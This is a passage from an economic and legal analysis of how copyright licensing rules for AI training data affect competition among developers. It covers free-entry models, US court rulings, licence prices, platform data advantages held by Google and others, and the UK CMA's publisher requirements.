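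A publisher that opts out can license its archive voluntarily, negotiating a price with one developer and refusing another. Peukert cites evidence that a small number of rights holders, such as stock-photo sites, account for most of the works withdrawn. In practice, the EU combines free use of most of the web with private bargaining over large owners' collections.

The UK's copyright exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain on protected works needs licences. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's, but artists and publishers fiercely opposed it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

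India's proposal goes furthest towards a statutory licence. In December 2025 a government committee recommended letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for a share of their revenue. Authors could not refuse, and one central body would collect the money. Developers would start paying only when the AI system earned revenue. The committee also wanted developers already making money from trained models to pay, which matters a lot for newcomers, as the example below shows. Peukert recommends a similar licence for the EU, with an independent authority setting the rate.

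### A free-entry example

Cournot's model of competition can show how the form of payment affects the number of firms. Suppose the price users pay is *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is the industry's total output. Each unit costs *c* to supply, and each firm also pays a fixed cost *F* to train its model. A firm selling *q* units earns (*a* − *Q* − *c*)*q* − *F*. It expands until the income from one more unit equals what it loses through the lower price on its other sales, which happens when *q* = *a* − *Q* − *c*. With *n* identical firms *Q* is *nq*, so each firm sells (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1) units and earns the same amount on each. Therefore

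profit per firm = ((*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1))² − *F*

Firms enter as long as their profit after training costs is not negative. Suppose *a* − *c* is 60 and the training cost *F* is 100. With five firms, each earns (60/6)² = 100 from sales, which just covers its training cost. If a sixth firm entered, all six would lose money.

A royalty of 10 per unit raises unit cost by 10, so *a* − *c* falls to 50. Only four firms can now cover their costs, each earning (50/5)² = 100 before fixed costs. Each sells 10 units and pays 100 in royalties. If the law instead requires a lump-sum licence of 100 before training, the fixed cost doubles to 200. Four firms would earn only 144 each before fixed costs, so only three can stay in the market, earning 225 each.

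| Rule | Firms left | Price above *c* | Paid by each firm | Paid in total | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Royalty of 10 per unit | 4 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Lump-sum licence of 100 | 3 | 15 | 100 | 300 | 3,333 |

Firms survive the royalty more easily because they pass most of it on. Four firms would charge 12 above cost without the royalty and 20 with it, so users bear 8 of the 10. A lump sum doesn't vary with sales, so it gives no firm a reason to raise its price until a competitor has left. Users do better under the lump sum here, although it leaves fewer developers. Governments could therefore reasonably choose different rules depending on whether they worry more about subscription prices or the number of independent developers.

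Most real proposals charge a share of revenue instead of a fee per unit. If serving another user costs almost nothing, this works like a tax on profit, so prices hardly change and the developer bears the cost. If *c* is zero, four firms could survive a share of up to about 30 per cent. On Kahn's figures, serving customers cost Anthropic roughly 15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so a frontier developer is probably closer to the zero-cost case than to the one in the table.

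In the same example, if no developer can do without the licence, a seller charging a flat fee would earn most by selling to a single developer and leaving it a monopoly. The seller could collect at most 44 each from four firms, 125 each from three, 300 each from two or 800 from one, for totals of 176, 375, 600 and 800. If developers can manage without the archive, each pays only for the improvement it brings, and the seller has less reason to turn buyers away. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most licences are non-exclusive, which is some evidence that developers don't regard many archives as indispensable.

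The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the calculation assumes identical firms selling identical products, whereas frontier developers and their products differ. The fifth firm also breaks exactly even without a royalty, so even a very small one removes it. If training cost 90 instead of 100, all five firms would survive a royalty of up to about 3.

### When incumbents have already paid or trained

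The result changes if some developers trained before the rule arrived. Suppose all five did, and the law then charges each of them 100 for a licence. Their training costs are already spent, so each can pay with the 100 it earns from sales and stay open. But only three can cover both the licence and the cost of training the next model, so the other two drop out when they have to train it. Someone who counted developers a year after such a law might wrongly conclude that it had done no harm.

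Exempting earlier training is worse for entry. Suppose three developers have already trained their models and owe nothing. A fourth would earn 144 from sales, which would cover training but not training plus a licence of 100. It stays out, and each incumbent keeps a profit of 125 that further entry would have competed away.

A royalty that only the newcomer pays is harsher still. If all four firms paid 10 per unit, the newcomer would earn 100 before its training cost and could just survive. If it alone pays, its rivals can undercut it, and it sells 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16. The same calculation applies to a newcomer that pays nothing but lacks an archive its three rivals have, if users value its model 10 less as a result. Equal terms therefore matter more than low prices in this model, since a royalty of 10 paid by everyone does a newcomer less damage than a royalty of 5 that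 it pays alone. (In that case it would earn 64.)

If an exclusive licence leaves every firm but the holder with a product worth 10 less to users, three firms survive. The holder sells 20 units and the other two sell 10 each, which gives an HHI of 3,750, higher than under any rule in the table. The holder earns 300 after its training cost, so it would pay up to 300 for the licence.

### What American courts have allowed

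Two federal judges in California ruled on training with books in June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that the company had no right to the millions of copies it had taken from pirate websites. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The payment comes to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

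The settlement's $3,000 per title compensates owners for past piracy and doesn't buy permission for future training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a newcomer could avoid this payment by buying copies. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, the same 482,000 titles would cost about $9.6 million. At the settlement rate they would cost $1.45 billion, about 150 times as much.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's training to be fair use even though Meta had downloaded the books from pirate sites. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) notes that he stressed the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence. He suggested that AI-written books could flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones even when they copy nothing, an argument known as market dilution. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) stresses that this argument was an aside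 on a point the parties had not briefed. Neither California ruling binds judges elsewhere.

The first appeals court to decide an AI training case ruled for the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, founded by three computer science students, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, taking many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit on 29 September that copyright protects 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

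The facts are close to the situation that worries economists. Thomson Reuters had used its own headnotes to train an AI search function, so the ruling lets an incumbent train on material it can deny to a direct competitor. But the court emphasized that Ross's system only retrieved existing passages and did not generate text, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers expect the pending cases against chatbot developers to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, sees the ruling as a warning to those developers. Critics at Authors Alliance think the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few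 ways.

The ruling probably threatens a specialised newcomer more than a general-purpose one. A chatbot trained on ten trillion tokens doesn't replace any single source in the way Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. A developer that used legal summaries to build a legal research product would be in a much weaker position.

Litigation is also a fixed cost, whoever wins. Ross cited the expense of its lawsuit when it closed its platform in 2021 (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*), five years before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic's settlement equalled about 9 per cent of its half-year operating costs, and the company survived it easily. An unclear rule can therefore resemble the lump-sum licence in the example, except that the newcomer doesn't know the price in advance.

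The next important decision may come from the New York court handling the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. On 1 September the US Justice Department filed a non-binding statement there calling training fair use, partly on competition grounds. It warned that the largest companies could gain "an oligopoly on LLM training due to licensing entry barriers" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). It also argued that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

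### What news and book licences cost

Developers have signed many licences despite claiming that they don't need them. Peukert puts deals with news publishers, scientific publishers and authors at $300 million or more by September 2025. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI makes up most of that sum, and many parties keep their prices secret, so the true total is probably much higher.

Among the deals with known prices, News Corp's is worth about $50 million a year. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a non-exclusive deal with Microsoft that included an initial payment of $10 million. HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 per book is higher than the $3,000 per book in the Anthropic settlement.

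A licence can shut rivals out even when the contract isn't exclusive. Peukert mentions volume discounts, early access and other preferential terms. A long contract can have the same effect if the publisher has little interest in negotiating again with a smaller customer. These terms are harder for a regulator to find than an exclusivity clause, and they leave the newcomer in the same position as a firm that pays a royalty its rivals don't pay.

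The burden depends heavily on the buyer's size. Licensing fees of $50 million a year would be about 12 per cent of MiniMax's total costs at 2025 spending rates, and around 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's in 2026. They would be 1 per cent of the costs of a newcomer spending $5 billion a year, which is closer to what competing at the frontier now requires.

A developer can't pay the price of professional works for all of a frontier model's training data. A book of 100,000 words contains roughly 133,000 tokens, so a developer paying $3,000 per book pays about 2 cents per token. The 482,000 books in the settlement hold some 64 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training set. At the same rate, the whole set would cost about $225 billion. Web pages would be far cheaper, but even at a tenth of a cent per token the set would cost $10 billion.

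Finding the owners costs money too. Peukert cites a 2010 study in which clearing the rights to a work cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising it, and in which nobody could identify or locate the owners of about 13 per cent of European books still in copyright. If each developer has to do this work separately, each faces it as a fixed cost. Sag argues that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for billions. He expects a market for a few concentrated sources, such as Reddit, but not for the remaining trillions of tokens.

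### Whether licensing entrenches the leaders

Michael Weinberg, a lawyer who writes about open technology, made an early case against licensing deals in 2024. Large media companies own a small part of the data a model needs but can afford to sue, so they can demand more money than their works' contribution justifies. Their deals become evidence of a market for training licences. Since harm to a work's market counts against fair use, a developer that buys a licence may weaken the defence of rivals that cannot afford one. Established companies could raise the cost of entry just by settling their own disputes.

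Courts have so far split on that last step. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm, partly because the reasoning is circular, since the fees are lost only if the law already requires them. The trial judge in *Ross* did count harm to a potential market for training data. Weinberg's mechanism is possible, but judges can block it, as the California rulings show.

Peukert's argument relies less on the courts. Negotiating, auditing and integrating a large archive takes specialists and capital, regardless of how much the developer sells. Companies with better data attract more users, and the revenue helps them buy the next archive. Large publishers can bargain for themselves while small ones are left out, so he expects concentration among publishers as well as developers. Google's power over publishers also lets it avoid some negotiations.

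Rights holders reply that data is an input like any other, and that developers already pay for chips, electricity and engineers. Nobody proposes, they argue, that Nvidia give newcomers free chips so that more of them can reach the frontier. They also say that professional works are affordable. Prices for single archives support this, since a company that can spend billions on computing can afford $50 million for news or a few million for academic journals.

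Unlike chips, data is nonrival, meaning that one developer's use of it leaves no less for others. Charging for an existing work therefore excludes some buyers without leaving more for anyone else. Peukert argues that paying for existing works cannot increase their number, but the prospect of payment may keep people producing new ones. He cites four studies of stock-photo platforms, most of which found that contributions fell by about 20 per cent after the platform allowed AI training or accepted AI-generated images. On this view, the harm that licensing does to competition is worth accepting for new works but brings no benefit for existing ones.

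Today's prices are also a poor guide to what publishers would charge if developers had to license training data. Publishers now bargain with developers that may be able to use their articles without paying. If a court or legislature ruled that out, publishers could threaten to withhold their archives, and prices would rise. The rights holders' claim that licences are affordable is strongest for non-exclusive licences while fair use still limits the price, and much weaker if every developer needs permission for every page.

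### The European Parliament study's model

Peukert's study tries to find the regime with the greatest total benefit. In his model, the value of an AI service to users depends on how much of the existing stock developers may use and on whether new works replace those that go out of date:

value = σ^γ × stock × μ^m

Here σ is the share of works available for training, and μ is the flow of new works divided by the flow needed to keep the data fresh, capped at 1. The exponents γ and *m* set how much missing works and stale data reduce the service's value. For instance, if opt-outs remove 10 per cent of works and γ is 2, the service loses 19 per cent of its value.

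This explains how the regimes rank. Under a free exception, σ stays at 1 but nobody is paid, so μ falls. An opt-out lowers σ as well. Voluntary licences can pay for new works, but high bargaining costs leave many old ones out. A statutory licence gives access to everything and charges a royalty just large enough to bring μ back to 1. With Peukert's chosen figures, the statutory licence yields benefits of $98.8 billion a year, against $84.6 billion for a licensing market with equal bargaining power, $79.8 billion for a free exception and $73.9 billion for an exception with opt-out. He presents the numbers as illustrations and has put the model online so that others can change them.

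Users receive most of the gain from the statutory licence that the study recommends. Their surplus is $96.7 billion under that licence, compared with $54.9 billion in the licensing market. Creators have good reason to oppose the statutory licence, because it leaves them almost nothing beyond their costs, while the licensing market gives them $32.2 billion.

The model represents competition with a parameter κ, which runs from 0 for a market with little rivalry to 1 for full competition. Peukert finds that a royalty distorts prices less when κ is high, and concludes that copyright reform and antitrust enforcement reinforce each other. But κ is fixed in advance, and the model includes neither training costs nor the number of firms, so a high royalty cannot drive a firm out of the market. The model therefore does not show how a licence changes the degree of competition, which is what someone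 judging entry needs to know.

The omission matters because the royalty in the main simulation takes about half of developers' revenue, leaving them $2.3 billion and giving creators $2.2 billion. At that rate Anthropic would have owed about $8 billion for the first half of 2026, when it already had an operating loss. But the industry is far larger now than in the data behind the simulation. If creators still needed $2.2 billion a year, Anthropic could cover the whole sum with about 7 per cent of its revenue, and would owe less if other developers paid their share.

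Peukert finds that setting the royalty slightly too high does little damage, while setting it too low leaves creators badly underpaid, so he would err on the high side. But firms can leave the market in the free-entry example, and raising the royalty from 10 to 11 reduces their number from four to three. A regulator who values the number of developers would therefore want to be more careful than Peukert suggests about setting the royalty too high.

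### The model in *Market Design for AI*

Dai and colleagues examine the other side of the market, where a single AI company buys from many creators. Each creator chooses how much effort *h* to put into a work, at a cost of (*k*/2)*h*². The company offers a price *p* per unit of effort, and the creator then chooses *h* = *p*/*k*. To get more effort, the company has to raise the price of every unit, so it pays *kh*² for the work, twice what the work costs the creator.

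For an original creator, whose work doesn't overlap with anyone else's, each unit of effort adds one unit of value to the model. The best level of effort for society maximises *h* − (*k*/2)*h*², which gives *h* = 1/*k*. The company instead maximises *h* − *kh*², which gives *h* = 1/(2*k*), half as much. This is the standard harm from monopsony, and it occurs even though creators have full legal rights and bargaining costs nothing.

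Creators who follow common trends lose less than original ones. Their works overlap, so even the ideal level of effort is low, and the company gains little by reducing it further. In a large market of similar creators, effort falls to about 79 per cent of the ideal. Dai and colleagues call the difference between the two groups an originality penalty. Market power takes original creators further from the ideal than imitators, but this doesn't mean they receive less per unit of effort.

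A second version of the model includes changes over time. As AI tools improve, ordinary creators rely on them more, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. The price the company will pay falls, and original creators may leave for other work. If all the original creators leave, the AI's accuracy cannot rise above a ceiling, even with unlimited amounts of similar text.

In this model, creators' effort drops to zero under free use because the AI company is their only source of income. Real authors also sell to readers and often write for reasons other than money, so the drop of about 20 per cent on the photo platforms is a more plausible guide to the effect's size, at least in the short run.

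The monopsony result suggests that rules that reduce the number of developers can hurt the creators they are meant to help. If a lump-sum licence leaves three buyers instead of five, each may find it easier to hold prices down. The effect could be weaker than in markets for ordinary goods, since an author can license the same book to all three. Dai and colleagues model only one buyer, so they cannot show how quickly prices recover as others enter.

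### Collective bargaining by creators

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all the creators and divides the money according to what each contributes. This would counter the buyer's market power and reward originality. They show that it can restore the ideal level of effort if everyone has full information. They caution that it isn't a finished policy, because real intermediaries know less and may not act in their members' interests.

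Part of their proposed payment is a lump sum. This does no harm when there is only one AI company, because there are no competitors to drive out. With several developers of different sizes, a fixed payment would burden the newcomer most. An intermediary meant to keep the frontier open to new entrants would have to scale the lump sum to revenue or waive it until the developer has customers.

Collective licences already exist on a small scale. Peukert names schemes run by the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. A published tariff prevents a large rival from negotiating a secret discount. But membership in these schemes is voluntary, and the biggest publishers can often get better terms by negotiating alone. A newcomer could therefore license freelance writers' work at a standard rate and still lack the major news archives.

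Bringing everyone into one organisation solves that problem but creates a monopoly seller. In the free-entry example, a collective maximising royalty income would charge 20 or 30 per unit instead of 10. Either rate brings in 600 in total, but three developers remain at 20 and only two at 30. Competition law also restricts agreements among sellers on a common price, so a collective of this size would need legal permission, which a legislature could grant on condition that its rates are supervised. Peukert would give the job to a public body similar to the US Copyright Royalty Board, which would review the fee periodically.

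A public body could choose the rate of 10 and keep four developers if it knew roughly what newcomers can afford. Established developers have more lawyers and better records, and they might favour a high rate if it hurt their rivals more than it hurt them. The body would need cost figures from companies that are trying to enter and from some that have given up.

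## Checking whether a platform's own data gives it an advantage rivals cannot buy

A published price list helps a newcomer only if the owner of the data will sell. Some of the largest collections of text and video belong to platforms, several of which train frontier models themselves. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can use their own material without negotiating with anyone, and they decide whether competitors may have it.

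### Three questions for any platform

A platform's own data gives it an advantage rivals cannot buy if the platform trains on the data, refuses rivals access or charges more than they can pay, and is the only practical source of the content.

A platform that trains its own models on its data has less incentive to sell that data to rivals. In the free-entry example, three established developers each earn 225 from sales. A newcomer with the platform's data would earn 144, so after paying 100 for training it could spend up to 44 on a licence. Without the data, it couldn't cover its training costs. A platform that builds no models would gain by selling the licence for 44. But if the platform is one of the three developers, the newcomer's entry would cut its earnings from 225 to 144. It would lose 81 and gain at most 44, so it refuses to sell and the newcomer stays out.

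A rival that has already trained its model is in a stronger position, because it will compete with or without the data. In the same example, the data would raise this rival's earnings by 128, from 16 to 144, and reduce the platform's by 52, so both would gain from a licence at any price between 52 and 128. A licence between two large companies is therefore poor evidence that a start-up could get one.

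| Collection | Does the owner train frontier models on it? | Terms for rivals | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's web crawl | Yes | Rivals must crawl for themselves | Most pages, except on sites that block rivals |
| YouTube videos | Yes | YouTube forbids training by rivals | Footage bought directly from creators |
| Facebook and Instagram posts | Yes, public posts | Meta forbids scraping | Very few |
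| X posts | Yes, through SpacexAI | X forbids training by rivals | Old copies |
| Reddit discussions | No | Paid licences | Old copies and search results |

### Meta, X and Reddit

Meta trains on public posts that adults share on Facebook and Instagram, most of which exist nowhere else. Its terms forbid automated collection, but in January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that they did not bar the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages without logging in. Requiring a login therefore protects Meta's posts better than its terms do.

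X similarly changed its developer terms in June 2025 to forbid anyone from using posts to train foundation or frontier models. It had also sued Bright Data, a data-scraping company, but Judge Alsup dismissed the original complaint in May 2024, partly because X doesn't own the copyright in what its users write. Old copies of X are a poor substitute for current access because much of the value of its posts comes from their being recent.

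Nobody outside these companies has tested how much a frontier model gains from either collection. Meta was not in the top four in late 2024 despite having billions of posts, so the gain is probably smaller than that from better methods or more chips.

Reddit builds no frontier model, so it has a reason to sell its data to several developers. In its 2024 stock market listing documents, Reddit valued its data contracts at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. Google and OpenAI are the best-known buyers. For a newcomer spending $5 billion a year, a licence at Google's price of about $60 million would add 1.2 per cent to its costs.

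Developers that use a platform's data without a licence risk a lawsuit. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. That October, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping firms, which it accuses of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. The case against Anthropic rests mainly on Reddit's user agreement, and the October case mainly on a US law against bypassing technical locks. If Reddit wins, a platform could charge for posts whose copyright belongs to its users, and developers could no longer safely avoid the fee by taking copies from search results.

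### YouTube and Google's other collections

Google holds several data collections that strengthen each other. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) uses Google as a case study of how a company can combine data from its own users with licensed, scraped and synthetic data. Radsch argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling how new data is created and who can get it, more than from owning a large archive. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) adds that Google's Personal Intelligence feature now lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail and Photos. Using someone's emails to answer their own questions is different from training on them, but it gives Google a product that rivals would find hard to match.

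YouTube comes closest to failing all three tests. Google trains on the videos, and YouTube's terms bar rival developers from doing so. Creators can decide whether third parties such as OpenAI may train on their videos, but Singh and Scott Morton note that creators cannot refuse Google.

Rivals have found partial ways around a platform's control of its data. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 spoken words a minute, a million hours contains about 12 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training set. The transcripts therefore add little volume, and the moving images are harder to replace. Developers can buy footage from creators for $1 to $4 a minute, according to a Bloomberg report of January 2025. At those prices, a million hours would cost $60 million to $240 million. A leading developer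 could easily pay that, but MiniMax would have had to spend between a fifth and three-quarters of its budget for the first nine months of 2025.

### One crawler for search and AI

Googlebot, Google's main crawler, copies web pages for the search index. Google also uses those copies to train AI models and to write AI Overviews, the summaries that have appeared above its search results since 2024. To answer questions about recent events, the system retrieves current pages and bases its answers on them, a technique called grounding.

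Publishers originally let Google copy their pages because it sent them readers. Search referrals became the main driver of their revenue within a decade, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*. AI Overviews weaken that exchange by answering questions on Google's own page. Singh and Scott Morton cite a Pew study in which users clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits with a summary and about 15 per cent of visits without one. They also cite a more cautious analysis, which found that in 80 per cent of cases Google had previously shown a featured snippet, an older kind of extract that also reduced clicks to publishers.

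A publisher that objects to AI training can block OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot without losing any search traffic. But if it blocks Googlebot, it disappears from a search engine that handles 89.2 per cent of queries (Singh 2026, *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*). Google therefore has less need to pay publishers for their content. It does license content from Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow, but Singh and Scott Morton describe these deals as exceptions.

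Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023 to let publishers refuse AI training while staying in search. It is an instruction in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. It covers whether Google can use pages to train Gemini models, and whether it can use them in the Gemini app and in Vertex, its AI service for businesses. It doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of search. Google's older snippet controls also apply to AI Overviews, according to its *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. But those controls also shorten or remove the text in a site's ordinary search listing, which can reduce the site's readership.

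Publishers learned in 2025 that the setting for withholding pages from AI training did not stop Google's search division from training on them. At the trial over remedies for Google's search monopoly, a government lawyer asked Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, whether the division could train on such pages. He replied, "Correct – for use in search," according to Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*.

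### What the 80 billion tokens measure

The best-known figure from the trial is that half of Google's training text came from publishers who had opted out. Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt out* traces this figure to an internal document dated 26 August 2024. According to the document, filtering out the material publishers had withheld removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. Search Engine World's *Half the web opted out of Google AI training Google trained anyway* reports that the judge, Amit Mehta, asked whether that meant 50 per cent, and Collins confirmed it.

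The document therefore describes text that Google had already removed. The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt outs* adds that, according to Collins's testimony, DeepMind did not use this text, but the search division still could. Singh and Scott Morton, and Jing (2026) in *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field*, instead treat the 80 billion tokens as what Google would have lost if it had honoured the opt-outs. Their reading is right for Google's search models but not for the Gemini models that DeepMind trained, which matter more for competition at the frontier.

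The document also does not establish Singh and Scott Morton's inference that half of publishers opted out, because a few large sites can hold much of the text. If Google trains Gemini on anything like the ten trillion tokens that OpenAI reports, the 160 billion tokens would be only about 1.6 per cent of its training data. The same kind of filter removed only about 8 per cent of the English text for Apertus, so professional publishers probably supplied an unusually large share of Google's 160 billion tokens.

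Jing argues that rivals cannot overcome an advantage of this size through innovation alone. The price of the data suggests that the leading developers could at least buy enough to offset it. At $3,000 per book, the rate in the Anthropic settlement, 80 billion tokens would cost about $1.8 billion, or 11 per cent of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. At a tenth of a cent per token, they would cost $80 million, which is trivial for Anthropic but about a quarter of MiniMax's nine-month budget.

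### How often publishers block each crawler

In Fletcher's 2024 study for the Reuters Institute, 36 per cent of top US news sites used Google-Extended, while 79 per cent blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Jing takes the difference as confirmation that publishers fear losing search traffic. Fletcher offered this as one possibility, but also noted that ChatGPT was better known and that OpenAI had released its crawler first.

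More recent figures show a smaller difference. In a check of 100 leading British and American news sites, which Press Gazette reported in January 2026, the marketing software company BuzzStream found these blocking rates:

| Crawler or setting | Who uses the pages | Sites blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl, and developers that use its archive | 75% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 69% |
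| GPTBot | OpenAI | 62% |
| Google-Extended | Google, for Gemini | 46% |

The two samples differ, so they cannot show a trend. But Google still has an advantage in the newer one, where 54 per cent of the sites allow it to train Gemini on their pages, compared with 38 per cent for OpenAI and 31 per cent for Anthropic. Common Crawl's high rate matters most to newcomers, which depend on its free archive because they have no large crawler of their own.

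Competitors can also get pages from other search companies. News Media Alliance's *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025) complains that Google, Microsoft's Bing and Brave make their search indexes available to AI companies. Publishers are not paid for this use either. A newcomer can use these indexes to ground its answers in current pages, though collecting a training set from an index that returns a few results per query is slow.

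### Why Judge Mehta dismissed three lawsuits

Judge Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search. But in 2026 he dismissed three suits in which publishers tried to apply that finding to AI, deciding before any trial that the facts they alleged, even if true, would not amount to an antitrust violation. He therefore did not rule on how much Google gains from publishers' content.

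Two local newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, were the first to lose, in March. They alleged that Google had monopolised online news, with 66 per cent of the market. They reached this figure by counting every visit to Google, YouTube and Gemini as a visit for news, an inference Judge Mehta called "utterly fanciful". *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that he also found they lacked standing, the right to sue over a particular harm. Their losses came from publishing news, and they did not compete in the search market that Google had monopolised.

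The newspapers also accused Google of tying, which means using power over one product to make customers take another. They said Google gave them search traffic only if they supplied news for its AI. But Google receives the news in that exchange, so the newspapers weren't customers who had to buy something extra. Mehta called the arrangement a sale in return for a supply and held that it was not tying as courts understand the term. He also accepted Google's argument that Search and AI Overviews are a single product.

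The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, lost to Google on 30 September. They had alleged reciprocal dealing, in which two parties agree to buy from each other and one uses its power to force the bargain. Mehta found no such bargain because Google never promised traffic in return for content, writing that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). Their tying claims failed because Google doesn't make any amount of traffic conditional on the content, and because the judge again treated search and its AI features as one product.

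The judge acknowledged that publishers are under financial pressure but thought it was for legislators to act, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

### The monopsony theory

Singh thinks the publishers described the wrong transaction. In her account, Google is a buyer that acquires content for both search indexing and AI. Because publishers cannot do without indexing, Google can make them supply their content for AI as well. The tie she describes is between these two uses of the content and does not involve search traffic.

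This answers several of Mehta's objections. A tying claim requires only a condition, not an agreement to trade, and Google controls whether a site appears in its index even though it promises no traffic. It no longer matters that Google receives the supposedly tied product, since monopsony concerns what a powerful buyer can demand. Publishers also have a better claim to standing, because they are the suppliers whom the buyer harms. They may not need to prove harm to consumers. In a payphone case that Singh and Scott Morton cite, a federal appeals court held that harm to the owners of payphone locations was enough.

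Singh and Scott Morton argue that indexing and AI are separate. They point out that publishers already sell AI licences to OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and that Google used publishers' pages only for search for many years. Google's internal documents also show that it considered letting publishers refuse AI training while staying fully indexed, and chose not to.

The theory is weakest on whether Google imposes the condition. Publishers could use Google-Extended to withhold pages from Gemini without leaving search, and the trial evidence suggests that DeepMind complied. The condition is much clearer for AI Overviews, but Mehta has twice treated them as part of search. A plaintiff would have to persuade him, or an appeals court, to define products by how Google uses the content rather than by what users see. Google's new controls also make the condition harder to prove for future years,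 though not for earlier ones.

Singh wants government agencies to bring the case because they have more resources than publishers. Jing would have rival developers sue instead. She considers them victims too, because publishers can freely refuse them text that Google gets at no cost. Rival developers could also afford the legal fees.

But developers would have to show that Google's access to publishers' text has harmed competition in AI, which is hard to show when OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier alongside Google. A start-up that failed for lack of data would be a better plaintiff. Jing also overstates the difference between Google and other developers when she says that the others all pay market rates or get blocked, because developers still train on large amounts of unlicensed web text. OpenAI is defending that practice in court, so complaining that Google doesn't pay would be awkward.

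### Google's defence

Google says Googlebot serves both search and AI because AI is integral to how search works. It has promised that using Google-Extended will not affect a site's ranking. It also told the British regulator that separate controls for training and grounding would let publishers free-ride by keeping the traffic from AI answers while withholding the text that makes those answers possible.

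Users seem fairly content with AI Overviews. In a survey cited by Singh and Scott Morton, 70.6 per cent said Google Search was at least as good as before the feature was introduced, and only 36.6 per cent would turn it off. Singh and Scott Morton argue that benefits to users cannot excuse harm to suppliers, and that the answers will get worse if publishers close. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) thinks competition law is the wrong tool. In a white paper, it accepts that AI summaries appear to reduce clicks but argues that competition law cannot guarantee payment whenever that happens.

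On the narrower issue of market entry, Google's best argument is that its rivals can crawl the same web. Some publishers block those rivals, but Google doesn't ask them to. The objection is that Google's power over search keeps publishers from blocking Google too.

### The British measures

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct without proving an antitrust violation. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers withhold content from training, fine-tuning and grounding, both in search and in other AI services such as Gemini. Publishers must be able to exclude a single page or directory from grounding in search. Google may not lower a site's ranking for using these controls. It must also credit sources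 clearly and tell publishers how often users see and click their content in AI answers.

The CMA did not give publishers everything they asked for. Google does not have to remove text from models it has already trained. It may also keep using open datasets that contain pages a publisher has withheld, because anyone can use those datasets. The CMA considered making Google run separate crawlers for search and AI but judged that better controls would achieve the same aim at a lower cost. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so duplicating it would have imposed a large combined cost on millions of sites. The CMA has postponed work on payment but says it will bring forward work on fair terms if necessary.

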